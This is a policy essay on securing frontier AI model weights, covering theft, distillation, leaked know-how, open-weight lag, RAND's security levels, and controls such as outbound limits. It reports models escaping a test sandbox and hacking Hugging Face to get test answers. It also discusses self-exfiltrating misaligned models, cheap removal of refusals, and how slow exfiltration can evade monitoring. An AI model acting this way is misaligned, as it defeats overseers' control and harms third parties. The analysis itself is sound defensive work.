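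Company policies are not much better as independent evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to secure weights in 11 of 12 companies' policies, with the Korean company Naver as the exception. The policies cover different sets of threats, but the companies would want to protect the weights even if the models were harmless, because the weights are their most valuable property. Anthropic's current policy is also not independent of Karnofsky's view, because he led its development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A better reason to believe the premise is that we can explain why such different threats depend on access to the weights.

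### How theft cancels other safeguards

Google's list of safeguards for public models includes refusal training, monitoring, verifying users, and detecting and repairing jailbreaks. Most of these measures work only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. A thief with a private copy has no account for the developer to suspend. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it cannot repair or withdraw the stolen copy.

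A stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them with further training. RAND researcher Sella Nevo concluded in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) that almost nothing would stop someone who has the weights from abusing the model. The thief would still need computing power, some knowledge of machine learning and perhaps details of the model's design, but Nevo considered these minor obstacles compared with producing the weights.

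The coding company Magic says in its policy, which METR quotes, that its refusals, monitoring and other protections are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession".

In 2023, Ladish and his colleagues tested how hard it was to remove refusals from Llama 2, after Meta had put considerable effort into its safety training. They reversed that training for at most a couple of hundred dollars while keeping the model's ability to follow instructions. Ladish had expected this to be possible but had not known whether it would be cheap. His explanation, which he admitted was incomplete, is that a model learns about harmful subjects from its original training data, and safety training teaches it to withhold this knowledge without erasing it. Filan asked why, in that case, developers find refusals so hard to teach. Ladish suggested that the behaviour may be shallow, and so easy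 to remove, but has to cover a huge range of situations, including different languages and ways of writing.

Since Llama 2, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but the problem persists. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for such safeguards, reports that even further training with no harmful purpose can weaken a model's protections. It adds that developers often test only the original model, which may make the safeguards look stronger than they are. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences designed to withstand further training can fail against simple attacks.

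A thief might also have a reason to remove safeguards that are there partly to keep the model itself under control. Ladish gave the example of a group that is behind in a race to build powerful AI. The group will be tempted to remove the original developer's safeguards if they make the model slower or less capable. Lahav, whose company Pattern Labs works on AI security, concluded more generally that solving the safety problem is not enough if someone can hack the system and undo the solution.

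Protections outside the company still work after a model is stolen, such as controls on DNA synthesis and quick repairs to vulnerable software. A stolen model also can't provide information it lacks, and removing its refusals does not make it more intelligent. Ladish said that the altered Llama 2 would answer any question but was "just not that smart", so it was not very helpful for many harmful purposes. Stealing a weak model may therefore do little damage beyond the commercial loss.

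This mechanism also explains why one security program can help against several threats. Google adapts its deployment safeguards to each capability, because a filter for questions about pathogens will not recognise a request for help with a cyberattack. But it notes that protecting weights from theft and tampering is generally useful against both misuse and the dangers of automated AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but a single chapter on security. Someone has to decide which requests are dangerous before a filter can block them, whereas securing the weights doesn't require that decision.

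However, the benefit of the lock depends on how well the other safeguards work. Suppose an attacker has a chance t of getting a dangerous capability through theft and a chance j of getting it by jailbreaking the public product. If the two are independent, the chance of succeeding by at least one route is:

Chance of access = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − j)

Suppose, with invented figures, that better security reduces t, the chance of access through theft, from 20 percent to 2 percent. If jailbreaks work half the time, the overall chance of access falls only from 60 percent to 51 percent. If they work 2 percent of the time, it falls from about 22 percent to 4 percent. Assuming that expected losses are proportional to access, weight security removes 15 percent of the loss in the first case and about 82 percent in the second. A developer therefore gets little for its money if it guards the weights closely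 but sells access to a model that anyone can jailbreak. Similarly, excellent refusals do little to prevent access if the weights are easy to steal.

### Models that escape and states that catch up

Weight security can also help against a misaligned AI, which might copy its own weights to computers outside the company. Magic's policy describes a case where a model with access to its own weights commits cybercrime and uses the proceeds to run more and more copies of itself. The developer could then no longer end the danger by switching off its own machines. Google lists protection against a model "exfiltrating itself" among the benefits of its security measures.

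Like the novice's threat, this one requires the weights to leave the company, but it involves no human thief and possibly no human purpose. That securing the weights helps against such different threats is evidence of how broadly it applies. This threat is also harder to stop, because the model is already running on the company's computers and may have legitimate access to many of them. Karnofsky worries that a very persuasive model could talk employees into helping it past the safeguards. Google acknowledges that RAND's scale was not designed specifically for the dangers of automated AI research and uses it because nothing better exists.

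A rival state that steals weights to catch up poses a threat even if it doesn't want to build a weapon or attack a power plant. The theft could change the balance of power or lead to a race in which the least careful state moves fastest. Karnofsky points out that a program that caught up by theft could then pull ahead if it spent more on automated research or was less cautious about safety.

How much a state would gain from stealing weights is uncertain. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models appears. Nevo replied that newer models matter for economic and strategic competition, although a theft might still move the thief years ahead of its own previous position. They matter much less for catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible remains dangerous after a better one exists. Delaying a theft by a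 year could therefore remove most of its value to a competing state but little of its value to a terrorist.

Google expects faster AI research to come from models integrated into a company's working methods, so a thief who had only the weights would miss part of the benefit. This is one reason it recommends security level 3, rather than a stricter level, for a model that accelerates research. The argument weakens as models take over more of the work, and Google recommends level 4 once a model can replace whole research teams.

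### Threats that need no theft

Even perfect weight security would not prevent harms that come through the ordinary product. A novice who wants a weapon can try to jailbreak the developer's own service, and a criminal may get the model's help with a part of a plan that looks innocent. Other harms can reach customers who use the model as intended, such as the discriminatory outputs and insecure computer code covered by the policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer.

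A model can also do harm from inside the company that is building it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* summarises OpenAI's account, in which the models escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment for testing), exploited vulnerabilities to gain further access, and compromised Hugging Face's production systems to obtain the answers to the test. The models did this while OpenAI was running them, so no one needed to copy the weights.

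Stronger isolation might have stopped them, and some of the barriers that keep weights from getting out could also contain a model's actions. Encrypting the weights or limiting which employees can read them would probably have made no difference. OpenAI responded by working on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Google's framework also applies separate safeguards, such as closer monitoring and limits on what the model can do, to high-risk uses of a model inside the company.

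A developer's leaders already control the weights, so they would not need to steal them to misuse a model. They could order staff to remove its refusals and use it to gain political or economic power. Company policies barely cover this risk. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough, for now, against insiders who might misuse its models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Its higher security levels may include measures that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone, which could stop a rogue employee or perhaps a single executive. These measures would be much less useful against leaders acting together, since they decide who gets access.

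Weight security could make this last threat worse. Karnofsky warns that if AI research speeds up enough, a company or country only a few months ahead might have vastly more capable models than everyone else, which could destabilise the balance of power. Good security stops rivals from closing the gap by stealing weights, so it protects the leader's advantage even if the leader can't be trusted with it.

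## How capabilities spread without theft of the weights

The second premise in the case for weight security is that someone who fails to steal a model's weights cannot readily get the same capability elsewhere. One way around weight security is to jailbreak the developer's service, but that leaves the model on the developer's computers. A rival can also build a separate model that the developer does not control, by training it on the first model's answers, learning the developer's methods or catching up independently. Anyone who owns a capable model can then publish its weights.

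### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The distiller starts with its own model, the student, and prepares a large set of prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming. It sends the prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, records the answers and discards the bad ones. It then adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to produce similar answers. Distillers particularly want the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer, because it lets the student learn the steps as well as the result.

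Distillation trains one model on another's answers, which can be collected through the ordinary paid service, so a competitor could copy a model's abilities even if its weights were perfectly secure. Many developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the terms of use. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said this had happened to them. Lawfare reported that Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that an attack on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries. The White House made a similar accusation in April, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

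On September 8, the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (cybersecurity) and the FBI (federal police) published a more detailed official account, the joint American advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government probably knew. The firms allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and spread their requests over many providers, using software that switches to another channel when a provider blocks one. Intermediaries known as "transfer stations" hide where the requests come from.

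The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these firms' strategy. This claim is less well supported than the claim that the campaigns took place. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a commentary published before the advisory, accepted that the scale of the campaigns showed distillation was valuable to Chinese developers, but noted that the public record did not show how central it was to any one of them.

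Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. One of the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The practice is also not limited to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk had admitted in court to using output from OpenAI's models to train models at his company xAI.

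A distiller gets the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompt it sends, but not the weights or any ability that the teacher's answers never showed. The skills that the agencies list are mostly commercial, including software engineering, mathematics, legal work and customer service. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions that developers typically use for a large model's initial training, so the distiller still needs a good base model, many chips and skilled engineers, which rules out a novice who wants to build a weapon.

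A copied model may also be less capable than it looks. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in the April memo that the copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he warned the copies still appear to match the originals at a fraction of the cost.

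If a teacher model refuses to write code that exploits software flaws, a distiller can't train on such code from it without finding a jailbreak. This might help to explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3, for which the company allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was far behind the leading American models in a test by British and American government testers. They measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, and the leading American models averaged about 76 percent. The Decoder's report on the test raised distillation as a possible reason for the gap, but a shortage of computing power could also explain it. The student doesn't necessarily learn to refuse, though, and K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

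Developers can make distillation less profitable. They can look for accounts that run around the clock, and they can vary the answers they give suspects or shorten the reasoning in those answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that a provider can quietly send a suspect's requests to a weaker model. An honest customer whose usage looks odd could then unknowingly pay for bad answers. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that developers can defend against distillation without making their products less useful. They can prevent it completely only by keeping the model, or at least its most dangerous abilities, off the market.

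### Leaked know-how

A rival may learn how a developer builds its models instead of copying the models' behavior. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building better models, such as a new network design, a way to clean training data or a technique for getting better answers from a finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study published in July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain per year.

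The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain insights without permission, in nine categories. Four cover running unauthorised code, stealing login credentials, and breaking or bypassing access controls. The other five are AI-specific attacks, human intelligence (such as bribery and extortion), access to data or networks, physical access, and supply chains. Most of the vectors also apply to weights. The study adds six for insights: former employees, people who reveal too much in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder, and poisoned training data that causes a model to leak secrets.

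The list is longer because insights are held in more places than weights and are easier to pass on. A developer can keep weights on guarded servers and off every laptop. Insights are in source code, documents, messages and the memories of the people who use them, and those people change jobs. Brundage imagines copying out a model's weights by hand, one per second. For a trillion weights this would take about 32,000 years (he says hundreds of thousands, which would fit a larger model), whereas someone can pass on an algorithmic secret in a sentence or two. Even the most valuable insights may be easy to steal. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind most current language models, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

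RAND defines five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to protect against a stronger attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on the corresponding protections for weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
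| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments for information; a ban on personal devices for AI research; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated networks; rooms shielded against eavesdropping; travel rules; reporting of personal relationships |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on insights; no staff shared between the top compartments; living quarters on site |

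The first two levels are close to ordinary good practice, but the last two would change how a research company works. Compartments are the main defence at the higher levels, because a spy who gets into one learns only part of the method. But they also keep honest researchers from combining ideas. The study leaves it to developers to decide which insights deserve this much protection.

These levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts in AI and security, not on measured rates of theft. The experts rated several attack vectors, including misconfigured systems, exposed credentials and former employees, as feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. They disagreed about expensive physical measures. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded facilities were worth the money, while most with a background in intelligence considered them essential.

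A stolen training method is worth less to most thieves than stolen weights, because only someone who can train a large model can use it. Anyone with enough computing power can run stolen weights at once. For a well-resourced rival, the method may be worth more than the weights, because it improves every later model too. Leaked methods therefore give a state that wants to catch up a serious way around weight security, but they are mostly of little use to a terrorist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note an exception for techniques that improve a finished model with little computing power, which a small team could apply to published weights.

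### Competitors who catch up

Competitors would reach many of the same capabilities even if nobody copied answers or leaked secrets. Researchers usually measure how quickly this happens by taking a new open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and finding the first closed model that performed as well. The time between the two releases, called the lag, reflects the combined effect of independent research, distillation and leaks, because nobody can observe them separately.

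Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January, based on an index that combines many capability tests. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag, about seven months, on a narrower test in which models judged photographs of furniture assembly.

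The gap in cyber capabilities between open-weight and closed models has been narrowing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They claimed that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it caused a stir in January 2025.

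The lag does not show how long today's best closed model will remain unmatched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on a different index. On that index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, with a score of 51, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60 by then. Similarly, the average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's scores are also uncertain, and the error ranges for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model at the time, overlap.

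Independent research at an average pace probably does not fully explain the short lag. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. At RAND's rate of algorithmic progress, six months should reduce the computing power needed by less than half. Distillation, unusually good engineering or tuning for the tests could explain the rest, as could an error in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative. If distillation explains much of the rest, blocking it would lengthen the lag and make weight security more valuable.

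### Weights that anyone can download

Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, publish the weights of leading models. If they kept their models private, their progress would help China but not a novice who wants a weapon. American companies also publish the weights of some models, though usually not their best.

Publishing a model spreads capabilities gained through the other routes to people who could not have used those routes themselves. A company with thousands of chips might distil an ability from Claude and release the resulting model, which a person with far fewer resources could then run and other developers could build on. Just Security points out that sanctions on the company that did the copying would not easily reach this later use of the model.

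Experts disagree about whether open release does more good than harm, but it clearly weakens the second premise. Once a published model has a capability, keeping another company's weights secret protects nobody from that capability. A company with good security can't control when this happens, because its competitor decides when to publish.

### What a few months are worth

If an equivalent model will soon be free to download, weight security can only delay the harm. A simple formula gives a rough value for the delay:

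Harm prevented ≈ h × T

Here h is the extra harm per month that a thief could do with the stolen weights, and T is the number of months until an equivalent model is freely available. Suppose h is $500 million, an invented figure. Security that prevents an otherwise certain theft then prevents $2 billion of harm if T is 4 and $6 billion if T is 12. Of these two cases, only the 12-month one would justify a $3 billion program. If the security instead lowers the chance of theft from 20 to 2 percent, the benefits fall to $360 million and about $1.1 billion.

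T also has to be measured from the day of the theft. If a thief needs three months after a model's release to steal its weights, the theft gives a one-month advantage when the lag is four months and a nine-month advantage when it is 12. Preventing the theft is then nine times as beneficial in the second case, rather than three times, which is the ratio of the two lags. For a model that the developer has finished but not yet released, T is longer than the published lag, which is measured from one release to the next.

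A short delay can still matter a great deal if people use it to prepare. Suppose the harm continues at h per month and stops once defences are ready, for example once software companies have repaired the flaws that the model can find. The table shows what share of the total harm a delay prevents if the theft would otherwise happen immediately.

| Months until defences are ready | Share prevented, 4-month lag | Share prevented, 12-month lag |
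| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 67% | 100% |
| 24 | 17% | 50% |

Even the present lag may be enough for flaws that companies can repair within a few months, but it gives only a modest head start on slower work, such as replacing old equipment in power plants. The delay helps little if nobody works on defences in the meantime. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

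A four-month lead may also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. If models made research five times as fast, four months would contain as much progress as 20 months at the old pace. A thief who stole the leader's weights could use them to speed up its own research, so h would rise sharply. But a rival with models nearly as good would also speed up, and might keep up without stealing the weights.

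The lag may be longer for the most dangerous abilities than for models in general, though the evidence is mixed. The low end of AISI's range of four to seven months for cyber tasks matches Epoch AI's overall average, but Kimi K3's poor result on the hardest exploits suggests that a broad set of tests can hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks. Developers can also lengthen the lag by restricting who may use a model, since people without access cannot query it to distill it. According to Engadget, Anthropic gave its strongest cybersecurity model, Mythos, only to selected participants in a program called Project Glasswing, and offered the public a different model with some of the same capabilities. When a developer finishes training such a model, nobody has yet published an equivalent. Stealing the weights is then by far the quickest way to get the capability, so they are worth guarding even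 if the weights of older models are not.

### Brundage's case for partial security

Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks developers cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that protection would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He finds this view reasonable and accepts much of the evidence for it. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the American government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged a heavily guarded Iranian uranium plant. But he thinks the doomers have too large a task in mind. A company that tries to keep every idea, product plan and line of code secret will probably fail, but it has a better chance if it concentrates on protecting the weights of its most capable models.

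The weights are slow to copy because they are so large, and hardly anyone needs to copy them. Customers and most researchers only have to send requests to a model and read its answers. A data centre could therefore route that traffic through narrow, closely watched channels and raise an alarm at anything else. Brundage admits that this is difficult but says he has seen no argument that it is impossible.

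He also points to security that has worked. No terrorist has set off a stolen nuclear weapon in San Francisco or New York. Companies routinely protect the private keys that underpin secure communication on the internet, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Neither example is a close match for model weights. A key is tiny and performs one narrow operation, whereas a popular model's weights have to be loaded on many chips to serve the public. Governments also tolerate delays and expense around nuclear weapons that would ruin a company in a race with competitors. Still, the examples show that people can sometimes protect a valuable secret in regular use, which is enough to rebut the claim that securing weights is hopeless.

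In early 2025, Brundage argued that people overstated the effects of distillation, since R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models. Kimi K3 and the agencies' advisory make that harder to maintain. But he also argued that some weights would always be worth protecting, because they cost billions of dollars to produce or perform very sensitive tasks, and the fast pace of the frontier supports that claim. He expects most algorithms to leak but worries less about them, because they are valuable only to someone with the hardware to use them, and governments can control hardware more easily than ideas.

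He would count it as success if stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent. This gets easier over time for older models, since competitors keep making equivalents cheaper, but harder for the newest ones. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against the Iranian plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and Brundage expected training runs to cost more than that before long. A state could then spend as much on stealing a model as Stuxnet cost and still save money.

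## How weights are protected, and against whom

The people who might want a model's weights range from amateurs to national spy agencies, and few of them have the billion dollars that Stuxnet reportedly cost. The third premise in the case for weight security is only that security can block many of these attackers. Testing that premise requires specifying which attackers a given set of measures would stop. Discussions of this question usually use terms from a report that RAND published in 2024.

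### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, based on published accounts of real attacks and interviews with 32 experts, most of them from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. The same nine categories, from unauthorised code to human intelligence, appear in RAND's later study of algorithmic insights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of secret uses.

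The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. For each attack vector, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. The report then assigned defences against that vector to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1, and adjusted the results after further advice from the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class except the two most capable, so a company needs to defend against them if it fears states, but not if it fears only criminals.

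Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login; regular software updates; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storage of weights on servers only; encryption in transit; outside reviews |
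| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output; encryption while the model runs; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

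The top two levels can involve the same state attackers, making different degrees of effort. According to RAND, the most capable states can carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A developer therefore needs SL5 only if such a state wants its model more than almost anything else. RAND says that systems at the lower four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly make that claim.

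Extra security in one place cannot make up for a gap in another. Excellent encryption does little good if a second copy of the weights is on an unguarded machine, or if an employee with full access takes a bribe.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public records are not enough to resolve this disagreement, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public.

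Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, co-wrote RAND's report, according to the company's summary of it, which is also called *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular works on AI security, so it presumably gains when developers take these threats seriously. RAND thanks Karnofsky for his help with the report, so his claims about weight security are not fully independent of RAND's framework.

### How the main controls work

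General security controls protect all of a company's systems, including its source code and customer data. Other controls protect only the weights, mostly by using the two features that Brundage pointed to, the weights' size and the small number of people who need to copy them.

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies of the weights. The developer stores them on a small number of central servers, never on laptops, and records every copy. Many other controls depend on this one, since the developer cannot watch or restrict access to copies it has lost track of. The developer also encrypts the stored files, so that a thief who gets a file but not the key cannot use it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends encrypting the files in hardware.

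The number of people with access matters as much as the number of copies. In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a company that lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent confident that each of them won't leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 percent. With ten employees, it falls to 18 percent. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve even 98 percent confidence.

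Requiring two people to approve every sensitive operation reduces the risk further, because a dishonest employee can no longer act alone. The chance that at least two employees are dishonest is about 26 percent among Nevo's 50 and less than 2 percent among ten. Even then, the two would have to find each other. These figures assume that employees turn dishonest independently, which is too optimistic if a spy agency recruits several at once. A careless colleague might also approve a theft without noticing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, suggests enforcing the rule cryptographically, for example by giving each person only part of a key.

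Most employees can do their work through a hardened interface, a program that stands between them and the weights. It accepts only a few kinds of request, such as running the model on a given input, and has no command for copying the weights out. The developer keeps the program short and simple so that people can check it thoroughly. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the number of people with access has to fall to the low tens. A good interface makes this dispute less important, because a researcher who can work through it loses little by giving up direct access.

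Encryption alone does not protect the weights while the model is running. The chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and someone who controls the machine could then read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read. Before it receives any secret data, the chip has to prove cryptographically that it is genuine and is running approved software.

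RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for weight security, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Two years later the hardware still had gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the security of the server's main processor, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products withstand physical attacks. Chips also cannot stop a thief from combining permitted operations to leak data.

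Insider programmes address the threat from employees who have legitimate access. The company checks people's backgrounds, monitors how they use sensitive systems and gives colleagues a way to report concerns. Some insider crimes follow visible warning signs, such as resentment at work or repeated conflicts with colleagues, so the programme brings together security staff, lawyers and the personnel department. Monitoring reduces employees' privacy, but it also helps against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account, because they appear as insiders in the company's systems.

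The company hires outside specialists to test its other controls by attacking it, then repairs the faults they find. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded team with access to the company's designs and code, and permission to act as a dishonest employee. At SL4, the testers need experience with intelligence agencies, and people and automated tools repeatedly try to get the weights out. A failed test attack is useful evidence that the controls work, but a state with more time and secret methods could still succeed.

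| Control | Level at which RAND introduces it | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer copies | SL2 | Only the weights |
| Fewer people with access to the weights | SL3 | Only the weights |
| Approval by two or more people | SL3 | Only the operations that need approval, mostly on weights and their keys |
| Hardened interfaces | SL3 | Only the weights |
| Encryption while the model runs | SL4 | The weights and other data on the same chips |
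| Outbound limits | SL4 | Only very large files, such as weights |
| Insider programme | SL3 | Everything |
| Outside testing | SL2, with a much tougher version at SL3 | Everything the testers may attack |

### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

An outbound limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. If the developer builds the cap into hardware, a hacker who takes over every program on the servers still cannot send data any faster. The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the permitted rate.

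A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file. Copying it out at 1 megabyte per second would take 11.6 days. At 100 kilobytes per second it would take 116 days, nearly as long as the four months by which open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones. By the time the slower theft was complete, the thief might be able to download an open-weight model that was almost as good.

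A thief can shorten this time by making the file smaller. Ordinary compression, which preserves every detail, usually shrinks weights only a little because the numbers have few regular patterns. Rounding them more coarsely shrinks the file much more. If the thief stores each weight in half a byte, the model may get slightly worse, but the theft takes half as long. A thief who can run training inside the system could also distil the model into a much smaller one and send that out instead.

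| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 100 kilobytes per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| All the weights, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| A distilled model with 100 billion weights, half a byte each | 50 gigabytes | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| All the weights, one byte each, using a tenth of the limit | 1 terabyte | 116 days | 3.2 years |

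The distilled model would lack some of the original's abilities, but the table shows why an outbound limit has to come with strict control over which programs can run near the weights.

The last row shows how long a slow theft takes, in which the thief hides a small flow of data in normal traffic to avoid setting off an alarm. The developer wants theft to take a long time because that gives it more chances to notice. Suppose monitoring has a 2 percent chance of catching the thief on any given day. It would then catch the thief 21 percent of the time over 11.6 days, and about 90 percent of the time over 116 days. If using a tenth of the limit also cuts the daily chance of detection to a tenth, a slow theft is no safer overall and takes ten times as long. Going slowly lowers the thief's overall risk only if the daily chance of detection falls faster than the rate of theft, as it might with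 an alarm that goes off only above a certain volume.

Whether a developer can operate under a tight limit depends on how it uses the model. A token is about four bytes of text, so a thousand employees who each receive 50 tokens per second need about 200 kilobytes per second. A million customers at the same speed need 200 megabytes per second, and a limit that high would let a thief copy the whole terabyte in under an hour and a half. The developer could divide its customers among many sites with separate limits, but it would then have more copies to guard, and a thief inside several sites could take a different part of the file from each.

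This may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about outbound limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do that work great harm. On these numbers, the supporters are right about a model used for internal research, and the critics have a point about a popular public service.

Thiergart and colleagues make such a limit the last line of defence in their standard, since it works even if nobody detects the theft. They acknowledge that it depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave. To reduce that output, a developer can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. The developer can also have the protected model write only a plan for an experiment and leave the details to weaker models outside.

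The limit applies equally to a spy, a criminal and a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out, so no one has to work out which of them is responsible. It doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive, and it doesn't protect algorithmic insights, which can fit into a short message.

### Getting to level 3

The kind of attackers that SL3 should stop have already broken into large companies. In 2022, a loosely organised hacking group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as the usernames and passwords of 71,000 NVIDIA employees. According to Jeffrey Ladish's February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the group got in by deceiving people and needed no advanced hacking tools.

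The 2024 RAND report described the SL3 measures in outline. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned them into a list of 262 security controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a general catalogue published by NIST, the American standards agency, which suggests that much of SL3 is familiar security work. RAND designed the list so that an organisation could introduce the controls step by step over 6 to 12 months.

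That period is an estimate, not a record of how long a developer took, but it matters for if-then commitments. A company that started on the day RAND published the list would finish between February and August 2027. A company that waited for a test to show that its model was dangerous could leave the model vulnerable to criminals for most of a year, unless it stopped using the model in the meantime.

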